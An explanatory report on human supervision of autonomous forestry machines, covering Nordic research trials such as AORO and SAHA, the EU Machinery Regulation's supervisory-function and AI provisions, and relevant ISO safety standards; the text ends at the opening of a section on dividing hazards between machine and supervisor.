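# Human supervision of autonomous forestry machines and the definition of abnormal machine behaviour

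## The machines, the work and how far it is automated

Human supervision of autonomous forestry machines means watching logging machines that run without a driver at the controls, and stopping, correcting or taking over from them when something goes wrong. Two kinds of machine do nearly all the logging in the Nordic countries. A harvester fells trees, strips the branches and cuts the stems into logs. A forwarder picks up the logs with a crane and carries them to the roadside. Almost all of these machines still have a driver in the cab. In autonomous mode, a machine performs its safety-relevant tasks without a person steering it, and the driver becomes a supervisor, who may sit in the cab, stand nearby or work from a distance.

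Supervisors need to know what counts as abnormal behaviour to know when to step in. The term covers any machine behaviour that the people responsible have decided must trigger a warning, a stop or an intervention. This can include a crane following its planned path exactly while someone is standing underneath, and exclude one taking an unusual but harmless path to a log. Deciding what is abnormal requires some knowledge of what the machines do, how they move and how much of the job a computer already performs. Public evidence about autonomous machines in the forest is limited, and most of it comes from a few research trials, mainly Nordic ones.

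### Cut-to-length logging

The harvester and forwarder together make up the cut-to-length system, which cuts trees into logs where they fall instead of hauling them whole to the roadside. The system developed in the Nordic countries in the 1970s, and by 1999 Scandinavian loggers used it for nearly all their work (Bolding, Conrad and colleagues, 2025). Fully mechanised cut-to-length systems now harvest about a third of the world's annual timber, according to *Expert-Based Ten-Year Forecast for Logging Machines and Systems in Sweden* (Lundqvist, Lindroos and Blagojević, 2025). The Swedish machines used for final felling, when most of the trees in a mature stand are cut, weigh 20 to 25 tonnes, and a forwarder can carry about another 20 tonnes of logs. In thinning, the other main operation, loggers remove around 30% of the trees in a middle-aged stand and leave the rest to grow, so the machines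 have to work between standing trunks.

*Drivers of Advances in Mechanized Timber Harvesting* (Lindroos, La Hera and Häggström, 2017) divides logging into five elements: reaching the tree, felling it, removing the branches, cutting the stem into logs and moving the logs to the roadside. The harvester does the first four. Its operator drives up to a tree and swings out the crane, which carries a harvester head. The head grips the trunk, saws through it and feeds the stem through its rollers while knives take off the branches. A bucking (cross-cutting) computer suggests where to cut so that the logs fetch the best price or match what a sawmill has ordered. Harvesters also record data on the logs they cut and can send the positions of the log piles straight to the forwarder's computer.

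After the harvester has passed, the forwarder driver follows its trail, looks for logs beside it and stops where the crane can reach several piles. The crane reaches out, grips one or more logs with its grapple and brings them back to the load space, or bunk. If the load mixes species or diameters, the driver sorts the logs in the bunk. When the bunk is full, the driver returns along the trail to the landing and unloads.

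Much of this work is judgement. The operator judges how soft the ground is, which tree to cut and which way to fell it, and whether one grip will lift a whole pile. La Hera, Mendoza-Trejo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the feasibility of autonomous forestry operations*, estimate that operators make thousands of forest management decisions a day. They make these decisions while also working the controls. Visser and Obi (2021), in *Automation and Robotics in Forest Harvesting Operations*, report that harvester operators in thinning make about 4,000 control inputs an hour, which is more than one a second. An autonomous machine has to replace both the judgement and the hand movements, and engineers have so far made much more progress on the hand movements.

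### The crane and the grapple

A forwarder crane is a hydraulic arm with few joints and a long reach. The Cranab FC8, a Swedish model with a reach of about nine metres, turns on its base, lifts an inner boom, folds an outer boom and slides a telescope in and out. The grapple at the tip can also rotate and open. On a standard machine the operator controls each movement separately with joysticks and buttons, and has to combine several to move the tip in a straight line.

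The joint between the boom tip and the grapple is unpowered, so the grapple swings like a pendulum. Hydraulic oil also compresses slightly and long booms flex, so the tip keeps vibrating after a movement ends. When a supervisor sends a stop command, the booms halt, but the grapple and anything it holds keep swinging for a moment. Some swinging and shaking is normal during operation, so on its own it is a poor sign of a fault.

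Forestry cranes traditionally had few motion sensors because their makers did not design them for automation. The FC8 belongs to a newer generation with sensors that measure all four crane movements. La Hera and colleagues report that Cranab and its partner companies offer no similar product for the grapple because sensors are hard to fit there. A control computer can therefore have a good measurement of the boom tip's position but not of how far the grapple has turned or opened.

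### Levels of automation

Lindroos and colleagues describe automation on a scale from 0 to 5 common in robotics and illustrate it with road vehicles. The forestry examples for levels 0 and 2 in the table are also theirs. They class boom-tip control as level 1 technology. With boom-tip control, the operator steers the tip of the crane and a computer works out the joint movements.

| Level | Division of work | Example from road vehicles | Example from forestry |
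|---|---|---|---|
| 0, operator only | A person carries out every task | None given | Chainsaw operator with a farm tractor |
| 1, operator assistance | A person carries out every task, with computer support for some actions | Cruise control | Boom-tip control |
| 2, partial automation | The machine performs particular functions by itself | Automatic self-parking | Harvester and forwarder with automatic bucking and computer-assisted crane control |
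| 3, conditional automation | The machine works by itself within set conditions, under constant supervision | Car that drives itself in a city while a person watches | Research machines |
| 4, high automation | The machine works by itself in a defined use and requests help outside it | Vehicle that needs no supervision until it meets an unfamiliar situation | None in the forest |
| 5, driverless | The machine works by itself in all situations | Vehicle that never needs supervision | None |

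The supervisor's job changes most between levels 3 and 4. At level 3, somebody watches all the time and can notice that something looks wrong, so an experienced operator's unwritten definition of abnormal behaviour may be enough. At level 4, nobody has to watch, so the machine's own software must detect that it has reached the limit of what it can handle and call a person. Somebody therefore has to write the definition down in a form that a computer can apply.

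Published automation levels for harvesters and forwarders differ. Lindroos and colleagues rate both machines at level 2 if they rely on automatic bucking and crane assistance, but elsewhere in the same article they put mechanised harvesting at level 0 because the operator still supplies almost all the input. Kreis, Hirz and Aumeier (2025), in *Evolution of the Human Factor in Forestry Automation*, rate today's standard harvesters at 2 and forwarders at 1. They use a different scale, where level 3 means remote control from close by and level 4 means remote control from a control centre. The only level 4 machine in their survey of the timber chain is an industrial crane that unloads logs at the mill. It works independently and needs a person only when an error or something unexpected occurs. A level number is hard to interpret without its scale, and describing the automation of each function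 is usually more informative.

Nearly all the functions on sale assist a driver who is still in the machine. Bucking computers have been standard equipment for decades. John Deere introduced boom-tip control for forwarders in 2013 and later extended it to harvesters. By 2017 buyers could also get cranes with motion sensors, systems that damp crane vibration, active suspension and electronically controlled hydraulic valves. Bolding and colleagues report that manufacturers were still introducing automated boom movements in 2025. *Ny generation skogsmaskiner från Komatsu*, in the Swedish farming publication Jordbruksaktuellt, covers an update of Komatsu's harvesters and forwarders that includes the engine, driveline, hydraulics, cranes and driver's environment, so these machines are still designed for a driver.

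Cable yarders, which haul timber up or down steep slopes on a carriage that runs along a rope, are the nearest thing to autonomous driving that forestry contractors can buy. They can send the carriage out empty and bring it back loaded automatically, while workers at each end use a radio control to attach and release the load. Remotely controlled machines are also available, although the best-known early example, the cabless Swedish harvester Besten, was never a commercial success, as Visser and Obi note.

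As of 2026, only in trials do forestry machines drive themselves through the forest, find logs or trees with a camera or laser scanner, or pick them up automatically. Kreis and colleagues found no fully autonomous machine in any step of the timber chain. Lundqvist and colleagues cite a 2024 trial in which a forwarder identified and grasped logs using a single stereo camera, and the European research project AGRARSENSE has been developing an autonomous forwarder.

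### The AORO trial

The most detailed public account of an unmanned forestry machine at work comes from northern Sweden, where Luleå University of Technology began developing a machine in 2014 called AORO, after the Arctic Off-Road Robotics Lab. La Hera and colleagues call it the world's first unmanned machine for autonomous forestry operations. AORO is a research platform, not a converted commercial forwarder. It has four wheels on swing arms that raise and lower the vehicle, a diesel engine, an FC8 crane, and a trailer that stands in for the load space. A satellite receiver with two antennas and a national correction service gives the direction the machine is facing and its position to within a decimetre. A stereo camera, which measures distance by comparing two images, points down at the ground ahead.

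A run goes like this:

1. The supervisor enters the route over a wireless link as a series of satellite coordinates, or waypoints.
2. The machine raises itself on its swing arms to clear stones and stumps.
3. It drives from waypoint to waypoint at a constant 2.3 km/h, a slow walking pace.
4. The camera scans the ground for logs all the while.
5. When the software detects a log, the machine stops about 4 m away and measures the log's position again at a standstill.
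6. It drives on, about 5 m past the log on average, and stops with the log almost beside the load space.
7. It lowers itself for stability.
8. The crane fetches the log and drops it in the trailer. The sequence then repeats from step 2 until the machine reaches the last waypoint or a person stops it.

A program called the activity manager switches between these actions and runs only one at a time, so the machine does not drive while the crane is working. Before each pickup, the program checks that the calculated position of the log is realistic for the crane. If it is not, the machine goes back to searching. This check is a small, built-in definition of an anomaly with a fixed response. To create the crane's movements, engineers recorded themselves steering it by joystick along the curved paths that professional operators use, and an algorithm adapts those recordings to each new target.

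The supervisor can switch the machine between an idle mode and an automatic mode, and a laptop shows how the experiment is going. A manual, wireless emergency stop runs on an entirely separate system. This matters because a stop button that depends on the control computer may fail when the computer does.

The researchers tested log recognition and crane control separately before testing the whole system. The error in a log's estimated position was about 3 cm when the log lay square across the direction of travel, about 10 cm when it lay at 45 degrees and about 30 cm when it lay parallel, where the camera had the poorest view. In 80 crane movements, some with an empty grapple and some with a 200 kg load, the boom tip ended up 8 cm from its target on average. Height was the harder part to control, and the deviation grew as the crane reached further out.

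The researchers tested the full task on a 40 by 30 m plot near Hörnefors in northern Sweden. Four waypoints defined a loop, and the researchers laid birch logs by hand along its two long sides, replacing each log after the machine had collected it. Over the whole test, the machine detected 23 of the 24 logs it encountered and loaded 21.

Two of the three failures came from wrong position estimates. The software detected the logs but placed them 74 cm and 68 cm from their true positions, with nearly all of the error sideways. The grapple opens to 140 cm, so it can catch a log up to about 70 cm from its centre, and both errors were close to that limit. The position estimates for the logs the machine loaded were off by at most 48 cm. In the third case the software never detected the log, so the crane did not try to pick it up. La Hera and colleagues attribute the failed attempts to poor image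 quality.

The average error in the full task was about 30 cm. (The published mean of 28.9 cm divides by all 24 logs, counting the undetected one as an error of zero.) This error was well above those measured in separate tests of the camera with a good view and the crane with a simple target, so testing the components separately would have missed most of it. A likely reason is that the camera sits at the front and the machine drives on after the last measurement. The crane then reaches for a calculated position with no camera of its own to correct it.

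None of the failures was dangerous, since each only left a log on the ground. They matter for supervision, though, because La Hera and colleagues describe no step in which the machine checks whether the grapple has caught anything. The activity manager would process a miss much like a success, so a person would have to notice it by eye.

Twenty-four logs is also a very small sample. If every log counts as an independent attempt under the same conditions, 21 successes out of 24 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 69% to 96%. At one failure in eight, the machine would leave about 30 logs behind for every full 20-tonne load. This assumes birch logs 25 cm thick and 2 m long, which weigh roughly 90 kg each if fresh birch weighs 900 kg per cubic metre, so that a load holds about 225 of them. The real count would differ because commercial logs are often longer and a grapple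 usually takes several at a time, but a supervisor could not attend to each miss in person and still look after several machines.

La Hera and colleagues acknowledge that the test conditions were easy. The machine picked up one log at a time, whereas a working forwarder picks up several. The site was a clear-cut with almost no obstacles except stumps and stones that the machine could drive over, so it needed no obstacle avoidance and had none. The logs were all birch, and the researchers had trained the detection software on 1,700 photographs from the same site, taken in dry and mostly sunny weather. The driving tests did include mud after persistent rain, and the navigation still worked. The machine had no sensor for the grapple's rotation, so it could not turn the grapple to match a log, and grasps were more likely to fail on logs exactly parallel or perpendicular to the machine. The researchers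 therefore had to lay the logs at an angle to the route. The machine also could not unload or detect when its load space was full.

Satellite positioning would be a problem elsewhere, because accuracy quickly falls to a metre or worse in dense forest, unlike in a clear-cut, and not every country has a correction service like Sweden's. The trial showed that navigation, log detection and crane control can work in sequence on real ground without a person at the controls, but it did not provide a failure rate that could be used to plan commercial work.

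### The SAHA harvester

A European research project has since tried to automate the harvester, which is the harder machine to automate. *DigiForest* (Camurri, Tomelleri and colleagues, 2026) describes SAHA, a harvester for selective thinning that weighs 4.5 tonnes, compared with 15 to 20 tonnes for conventional machines. It stands on four legs that adjust independently to uneven ground. A laser scanner, a camera, a motion sensor and a satellite receiver are mounted together on the side of its arm.

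Before SAHA moves, walking and flying robots scan the forest and build a three-dimensional map, and a person picks the tree on that map. The machine then works by itself up to the cut. It finds its position by matching its laser scanner measurements against the map. If the tree is out of reach, it drives closer, choosing among short, precalculated manoeuvres that avoid obstacles and ground too rough to stand on. The arm moves the harvester head to the trunk with an accuracy of around 5 cm and puts the clamp in position. The machine then waits for the operator to press a button before starting the saw.

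The project team tested the machine in a forest near Stein am Rhein in Switzerland and describes the result as fully automated cutting of target trees. That description fits the driving, reaching and cutting movements, but it fits the whole job less well, because a person still chose the tree and pressed a button to approve the cut. The button puts the human check at the only step that cannot be undone and leaves the reversible steps to the machine. However, the check depends on how well the operator can see the area around the tree, and pressing a button a few hundred times a day could easily become a habit.

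Camurri and colleagues do not report how many trees SAHA cut, how many attempts failed or how often somebody had to step in. They do report how far a walking survey robot in the same project travelled between human interventions. It covered 102.5 m on average, on four missions of about eight minutes each over a path of 152 m. A 50 kg robot that carries a scanner is very different from a harvester, but an employer would need the same kind of figure, in distance or time, to decide how many machines one supervisor can watch. No such figure is available from either the AORO trial or the SAHA trial.

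### Why forwarders are likely to come first

La Hera and colleagues expect forwarders to reach full automation sooner than harvesters because the forwarder follows the harvester, which has already made a trail that is wide enough to drive on and has few obstacles. The logs lie in piles alongside the trail, where a camera can detect them fairly easily unless snow covers them. The harvester could also provide a digital record of where it drove and where it left the logs. In 2024 such path data was not yet readily available, so the AORO supervisor had to type in waypoints.

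A harvester has none of these advantages. It works among standing trees and has to make its own way to each one. Lindroos and colleagues point out that automating the choice of which tree to fell, or how to cut up the stem for the most value, requires sensors that can detect the quality of the wood as well as its position. Visser and Obi add that an autonomous harvester must be able to tell a tree from a person. They consider moving timber out of the forest the most realistic near-term use of autonomy, partly because farming and mining have already automated similar transport.

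Labour makes up about 30% to 40% of the running costs of European mechanised logging, so Visser and Obi argue that an autonomous machine can be slower than a manned one and still be cheaper. Automation would also relieve operators of the monotonous work of driving the same trails for hours.

Driverless transport over rough ground is also advancing outside forestry. On 29 October 2026, a Norwegian tracked military vehicle carried five tonnes without a driver along a 1.7 km course of mud, water, boulders and narrow forest track, according to Nexithon Technologies' *FLEX L12 goes fully autonomous with five tonnes on its back* (2026). This was a single run in front of invited guests, and the vehicle did not have to load logs, but carrying a heavy load over rough ground is roughly half of what a forwarder does.

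Swedish practitioners largely share this view. Lundqvist and colleagues asked nine experts from forest companies, a forest owners' association and a research institute what the most competitive logging systems would look like by 2033. The experts' organisations took part in about 48% of the Swedish harvest in 2022. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's average and then answer again. All nine strongly agreed that better automation technology would be available by 2033. They proposed 23 machine systems, and eight of the experts ranked them from most to least promising.

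Systems that automated only the driving of the transport machine, both empty and loaded, had the best average rank, 7.3. Systems that automated the harvester's crane work averaged 14.7, and fully automated systems averaged 14.8. The experts also expected the harvester and forwarder pair to remain dominant. The ranking is less certain than it looks, because the experts ranked whole systems, including their energy source, only three systems fell into the top group, and opinions on those three varied widely. Lundqvist and colleagues suspect that crane automation may have more potential than the panel thought, given recent successes with automated log grasping.

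Forecasts in this field deserve some scepticism. Visser and Obi cite a 2017 study which concluded that most forestry machines would have remote control by 2025, but the standard machines that Kreis and colleagues surveyed in 2025 still had an operator on board. The Swedish panel's question concerned only machines at concept level, which Lundqvist and colleagues define as test machines that can do operational work but have not yet been adapted for series production or tested for compliance with legislation.

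## What the law and the safety standards require

An autonomous forwarder has to comply with machinery law before anyone can sell it. In the EU, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace Directive 2006/42/EC on 20 January 2027. The Directive was written on the assumption that a driver or operator was responsible for a mobile machine's movements. The new Regulation has rules for mobile machines that work without a driver and for the people who supervise them.

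The Regulation sets health and safety requirements in general terms and leaves most of the technical detail to voluntary standards. A standard gains legal weight when the Commission harmonises it by publishing a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a machine built to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers, as the European Commission explains in its request for new machinery standards. A manufacturer that doesn't use a harmonised standard must show through its own risk assessment and tests that the machine is safe enough.

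### Start date and scope

The Regulation originally gave 14 January 2027 as its start date. A correction issued five days after the Regulation was published moved the start to 20 January, according to *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an overview by the machine safety software company IBF Solutions. Dealers can keep selling machines that a manufacturer placed on the market under the Directive before 20 January 2027.

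The Regulation covers harvesters, forwarders and machinery mounted on forestry tractors, but not the tractors themselves, because they have their own approval law. Research machines are exempt only for temporary use in laboratories, so the exemption would be hard to apply to a machine like AORO working on a clear-cut. A company that builds a machine for its own use counts as a manufacturer. A workshop that converts an existing forwarder to drive itself can also count as one if the conversion creates a new hazard or increases a risk that calls for new protective devices and changes to the safety control system.

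The Regulation covers the design and sale of machines. EU countries may make their own rules to protect the workers who use them. The Regulation does not limit how many machines one person may supervise.

### The supervisory function

The European Union defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with an autonomous mode, in which all its essential safety functions work "without permanent interaction of an operator". The definition depends on the safety functions, not on how much of the job the machine does. A forwarder that stops by itself for anyone nearby could therefore qualify even if a person has to point out every log, but one that relies on somebody watching to stop it would not, however well it finds and loads logs.

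The supervisory function is a device for remote, non-permanent surveillance, through which the supervisor receives information or alerts and gives the machine limited orders. Autonomous machines must have one "where relevant", a condition that the Regulation does not explain. For a machine that has one, the main requirements are these:

- The supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning in the area where it travels and works.
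- The information must alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require intervention.
- The only remote actions allowed are starting the machine, stopping it, and moving it to a safe position and a safe state.
- The function must allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational.
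- If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate.

The second requirement is the closest the law comes to defining abnormal behaviour. It leaves the manufacturer with the difficult task of choosing measurements that would reveal an unforeseen situation, because software cannot report one without them. The requirement also concerns safety more than quality of work. When AORO's grapple missed a log, it was harmless and easy to foresee, so the Regulation would probably not require an alert, although a contractor would want one.

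The list of permitted actions does not include steering. If a supervisor frees a stuck forwarder by working its crane from a screen, that is remote control, and the Regulation treats the supervisor as the machine's driver. The machine must then meet a separate set of requirements. It must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. One console can offer both supervision and remote control, but the designer must keep them separate and make clear which one is in use.

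Read literally, the condition about seeing the machine applies to stopping as well as starting, so a supervisor whose camera picture froze would lose the remote stop when it was most needed. This can hardly be the intention, since the Regulation also gives stop controls priority over start controls and requires that a failed wireless connection must not create a hazard. A machine that stops by itself as soon as the supervisor loses the view would meet all of these requirements. It could stop often in a forest with patchy radio coverage, though, and the Regulation sets no limit on how long an interruption can last before the function counts as inactive.

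The machine's control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even while carrying out a supervisor's order, so a remote start must not override a device that has detected a person. To keep people safe, the European Union requires manufacturers either to have the machine work in a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, or to equip it with devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles. Manufacturers must do both where the risk assessment calls for it. A logging site moves constantly and is difficult to fence, so most forestry machines will need detection devices. AORO had none and could have met this requirement only inside an enclosed zone.

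Elsewhere, the Regulation requires designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". This favours alerts over watching a screen all day and fits poorly with level 3 automation, where somebody watches constantly. Manufacturers also have to set the limits of the safety functions in their risk assessment, and neither an operator nor the machine's own learning may change settings in a way that could create a hazard. A contractor may therefore adjust an alarm for missed logs but not the distance at which the crane stops for a person.

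Machines whose behaviour can evolve by itself must be able to record the data behind their safety-related decisions, and these records must be kept for one year. A log of interventions and safety software versions must be kept for five years. Both are kept only to prove compliance if an authority asks for them. A contractor who wants to use them to investigate a fault would have to agree on access with the manufacturer.

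The Regulation does not settle how its rules apply to an autonomous crane. Its chapter on mobile machines has new provisions on autonomy, but its chapter on lifting still requires hold-to-run controls, which move a load only while a person keeps a lever or button pressed. For movements with no risk of collision, it allows controls that stop the machine automatically at preselected positions instead. A crane swinging logs between standing trees does not obviously qualify for this exception. Where the state of the art puts an objective out of reach, the Regulation requires the design to come as close to it as possible. A standard for autonomous timber cranes could define what that means in practice.

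### When an outside body has to assess the machine

For most machines, the manufacturer checks compliance itself and signs a declaration. The Regulation's Annex I lists the exceptions, which include portable chainsaws but not harvesters or forwarders. Even a driverless forwarder can therefore reach the market largely on the basis of its manufacturer's declaration.

Part A of the annex lists safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving", along with machines that have such systems built in. These need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has approved for the task. For a machine with a built-in system, the assessment covers only that system.

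Part B includes logic units for safety functions and devices for detecting people. Manufacturers can assess these products without a notified body if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, according to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). Otherwise, they need a notified body for Part B products too.

Whether software needs outside assessment depends first on whether it performs a safety function. A program that learned to recognise people and stop the crane for them would perform one. AORO's software learned to recognise logs from photographs, but finding logs is not a safety function, so it would not need outside assessment.

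It is unclear whether an image recognition program would also count as "self-evolving", which is not among the 38 terms the Regulation defines in its opening articles. Such a program usually stops learning before the machine is sold and then changes only when it is updated. A narrow reading would therefore leave it out of Part A, while a broad reading would include it because its behaviour came from training data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. The reading adopted determines whether a typical camera system for detecting people has to go to a notified body. The Commission's expert group is preparing a non-binding guide to the Regulation that will cover AI.

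### How the AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets its own requirements for AI that it classes as high-risk. For AI built into products, this class mainly covers safety components in products that need third-party assessment. Under the original Act, the manufacturer of a machine with such a component would have had to comply with both laws.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changed this by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The only provisions of the Act that still apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery are Article 60a, Articles 102 to 112, and Article 6(1), which defines this class of AI. Three articles on testing AI under regulatory supervision can also apply once machinery law contains the corresponding requirements. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational safety in Europe,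 explains that manufacturers in principle no longer need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

The Commission has to bring the substance of the AI Act's requirements back through machinery law, by adding requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation that must apply by 2 August 2028. These have to reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, record-keeping, quality management and the reporting of serious incidents. They also have to reflect its article on human oversight, which requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much and stop it. The Commission will need to reconcile this with the existing rules on the supervisory function, which cover what supervisors can see and do but not what they understand.

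The amendment also rewrote the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The preamble adds that AI used solely for automation, convenience or better performance does not fulfil a safety function. A program that plans a crane's path is hard to classify because its purpose is automation, but an error could make the crane swing a log into somebody.

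### The standards one by one

Six standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) matter most for an autonomous forestry machine. Only one of them is about forestry.

ISO 12100 gives the general method for making any machine safe. The designer defines the limits of the machine's use, identifies the hazards, estimates the risk from each and decides which risks to reduce. Removing the hazard by design comes first, then guards and protective devices, and only then warnings and instructions. The method applies to driverless forwarders, but the standard contains no requirements specific to them. A draft revision would allow other solutions where fixed or interlocked guards are impractical. France told the European Commission's expert group in April 2026 that this appears to conflict with the Regulation's requirement for physical barriers. The outcome matters for machines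 like harvesters, because a saw on the end of a crane cannot be fenced off.

ISO 11850 sets general safety requirements for self-propelled forestry machines, including harvesters and forwarders. It covers hazards in normal operation and servicing, and much of it concerns the safety of the operator on board, including safe access to the cab, the controls and rollover protection. It excludes remote control and repairs by professional mechanics. The standard is being revised.

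ISO 17757 is the standard closest to what an autonomous forwarder needs, but it applies to earth-moving and mining machines. It treats the machine as part of a larger system that includes positioning, sensing, communications, the supervisor's equipment and control over who enters the area where autonomous machines work. Controlling access is realistic in a gated mine but much harder in a Nordic forest, where the public has a right to walk. The standard excludes remote control unless it is part of the autonomous system.

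ISO 15817 covers remote control of earth-moving machines. It deals with a person who drives the machine from outside the cab, so it contains little about a supervisor who steps in only occasionally.

ISO 18497:2024 applies to partially automated, semi-autonomous and autonomous farm machinery and tractors. Its four parts cover design principles, systems that protect people and obstacles, zones for autonomous operation, and testing. Farming is more like forestry than mining is, because the ground is soft, the sites are open and small contractors do much of the work. But the standard is meant for fieldwork, where a machine seldom has to tell a person from a tree trunk or lift heavy loads overhead with a long crane.

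ISO 13849 deals with the reliability of safety functions and applies to machines of all kinds.

### Performance levels

ISO 13849-1 grades the parts of a control system that carry out a safety function. The grade, called a performance level, runs from a (the lowest) to e (the highest). Each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the safety function unable to protect anyone.

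| Performance level | Probability of a dangerous failure per hour | At the upper limit, one dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 333,000 hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |

An autonomous forwarder may have a function that stops its crane when a person enters the danger zone. To find the level this function needs, the designer considers how serious an injury could be, how often or how long people are exposed to the danger, and whether they could get out of the way. The injury could be serious, since a swinging log can kill. Exposure is assumed to be infrequent and short, because few people approach a working forwarder. A person could hardly get out of the way, because the end of a long crane moves too fast. This combination requires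 level d. The function would need level e if people were often near the machine, and level c if they were seldom there and could easily step aside.

The designer then checks whether the planned system reaches level d. The simplest design is a single chain of one sensor, one controller and one hydraulic valve. However good the parts are, the standard lets the designer assume an average of at most 100 years of running time before a dangerous failure. That is 876,000 hours, or a probability of about 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which meets level c but falls just short of d. The designer therefore has to add automatic self-testing or a second, independent chain that can stop the crane if the first one fails. The standard also requires measures against software errors and against single causes, such as water in a connector, that could disable both chains at once.

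If each forwarder worked 3,000 hours a year and its stop function only just reached level d, one machine would have a dangerous failure about once in 333 years, and a fleet of 500 would have one or two a year. Somebody would be hurt only if a person was in the machine's way before anyone noticed the failure.

A performance level describes how often equipment breaks down, but not how well it detects objects. AORO's software missed one log in 24 because of poor image quality, without any reported breakdown. A detector could miss a person in the same way and still have level d. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers this kind of shortcoming. ISO 13849 also has no performance level for people, so if a manufacturer's safety case depends on a supervisor noticing a problem and pressing stop, the standard provides no way to quantify how reliably the supervisor will do so.

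The standard also leaves the designer, or a standard for the type of machine, to specify which safety functions are needed and at what level. No such machine-specific standard exists for the autonomous functions of a forwarder.

### One forwarder checked against the standards

The table covers a hypothetical 20-tonne autonomous forwarder from design to repair. The manufacturer wants to sell the machine, which a supervisor would oversee from a van at the landing.

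| Stage | Most relevant standard | What no standard covers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | ISO 12100 | A list of the hazards of driverless forestry work |
| Frame, brakes and guards | ISO 11850 | Little, although the protection for a driver loses its purpose if nobody is on board |
| Driving along the trail | ISO 17757 (mines), ISO 18497 (farms) | Limits for slope, soft ground, stumps and poor satellite reception in the forest |
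| Stopping for a person | ISO 13849 for reliability, ISO 18497 for detection on farms | How reliably the machine must detect a person among trunks and branches |
| Loading with the crane | ISO 11850 for the machine in general | Autonomous crane work, including what to do with a log in the grapple when the machine stops |
| Alerting the supervisor | ISO 17757 (mines) | Which events in forestry must trigger an alert |
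| Freeing the machine by remote control | ISO 15817 (earth-moving machines) | Remote control of a forwarder or its crane |
| Repair in the forest | ISO 12100 for general principles | Protecting a mechanic from a machine that can start moving by itself |

The manufacturer can sensibly borrow from the mining and farming standards, but following them does not give a presumption of compliance, because they do not cover forwarders. The manufacturer has to explain in its technical documentation why a rule for a dump truck or a tractor is also adequate for a machine with a crane working among trees, and two manufacturers could reach different answers and both sign valid declarations.

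The standards leave the widest gaps in covering the crane and remote control. The mining and farming standards describe vehicles that drive themselves over rough ground, but neither was written for a machine with a long crane and a swinging load. ISO 11850 and ISO 17757 both have exclusions for remote control, and the standard that covers it in mining does not extend to forestry. Yet a supervisor is likely to use remote control when something has already gone wrong.

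### What has been harmonised by late 2026

At the end of April 2026, no standard had been harmonised with the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission's minutes, dated 23 June, still describe the first decision as upcoming. The construction equipment association CECE reported in *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026) that the first batch was expected in the third quarter of the year. A manufacturer preparing a machine for January 2027 has to check the Official Journal to see whether that batch has appeared and what it contains.

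The existing list, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/1586* (2023), belongs to the old Directive. It covers about 800 harmonised standards, including the European versions of ISO 12100, ISO 13849-1 and ISO 11850. The Commission plans to carry over nearly all of them, leaving out obsolete or withdrawn ones. CECE reports that the Commission will list a standard with a restriction if it falls short of the new requirements on AI, autonomous behaviour, cybersecurity or rollover. ISO 11850 would probably get a restriction, so a manufacturer could still rely on it for the cab steps and brakes but not for the autonomous mode.

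New standards are also late. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on autonomous mobile machinery, "with or without supervisory function", by 20 January 2026. Three months after that deadline, the bodies had submitted 665 comparisons of existing standards with the Regulation, and at least 60 to 80 more were still to come.

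Forestry shares an entry in the request with agriculture, horticulture and gardening. The entries for construction machinery and non-road mobile machinery mention automated and remote operation, but the forestry entry does not. Work on forestry machines could still come under the general entry on autonomous machinery, and follow-up standards are not due until 2034.

The Commission may also be able to fill the gap by adopting common specifications, which are technical rules that EU law allows in some cases to take the place of a missing standard. In March 2026 the EU institutions were negotiating changes to the rules on these specifications (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

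### Great Britain

Great Britain, which has a sizeable mechanised forestry industry, has kept its older rules. The Department for Business and Trade's *Notice of Publication 0139/26* (8 August 2026) lists standards under the Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008, which brought the EU's old Directive into British law. The government "designates" standards instead of harmonising them, with much the same effect.

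The 2008 regulations follow the Directive, so they neither define autonomous mobile machinery nor set specific requirements for a supervisory function. Manufacturers must still make the machine safe, but they have to work out what supervision requires from general rules on controls, stopping and risk assessment. In Northern Ireland, the EU's Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, as the Northern Ireland Assembly notes. An autonomous forwarder could therefore need a supervisory function that meets the EU's requirements there, even though the domestic rules that apply in Scotland would not specifically require one.

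## Deciding which hazards the machine handles and which the supervisor handles

EU law requires an autonomous machine to perform its safety functions by itself, but it also requires alerts for dangerous situations in which the supervisor has to intervene. The manufacturer therefore has to decide which hazards to leave to the supervisor. The decision depends mainly on time, because the supervisor has to notice the danger and stop the machine before harm becomes unavoidable.

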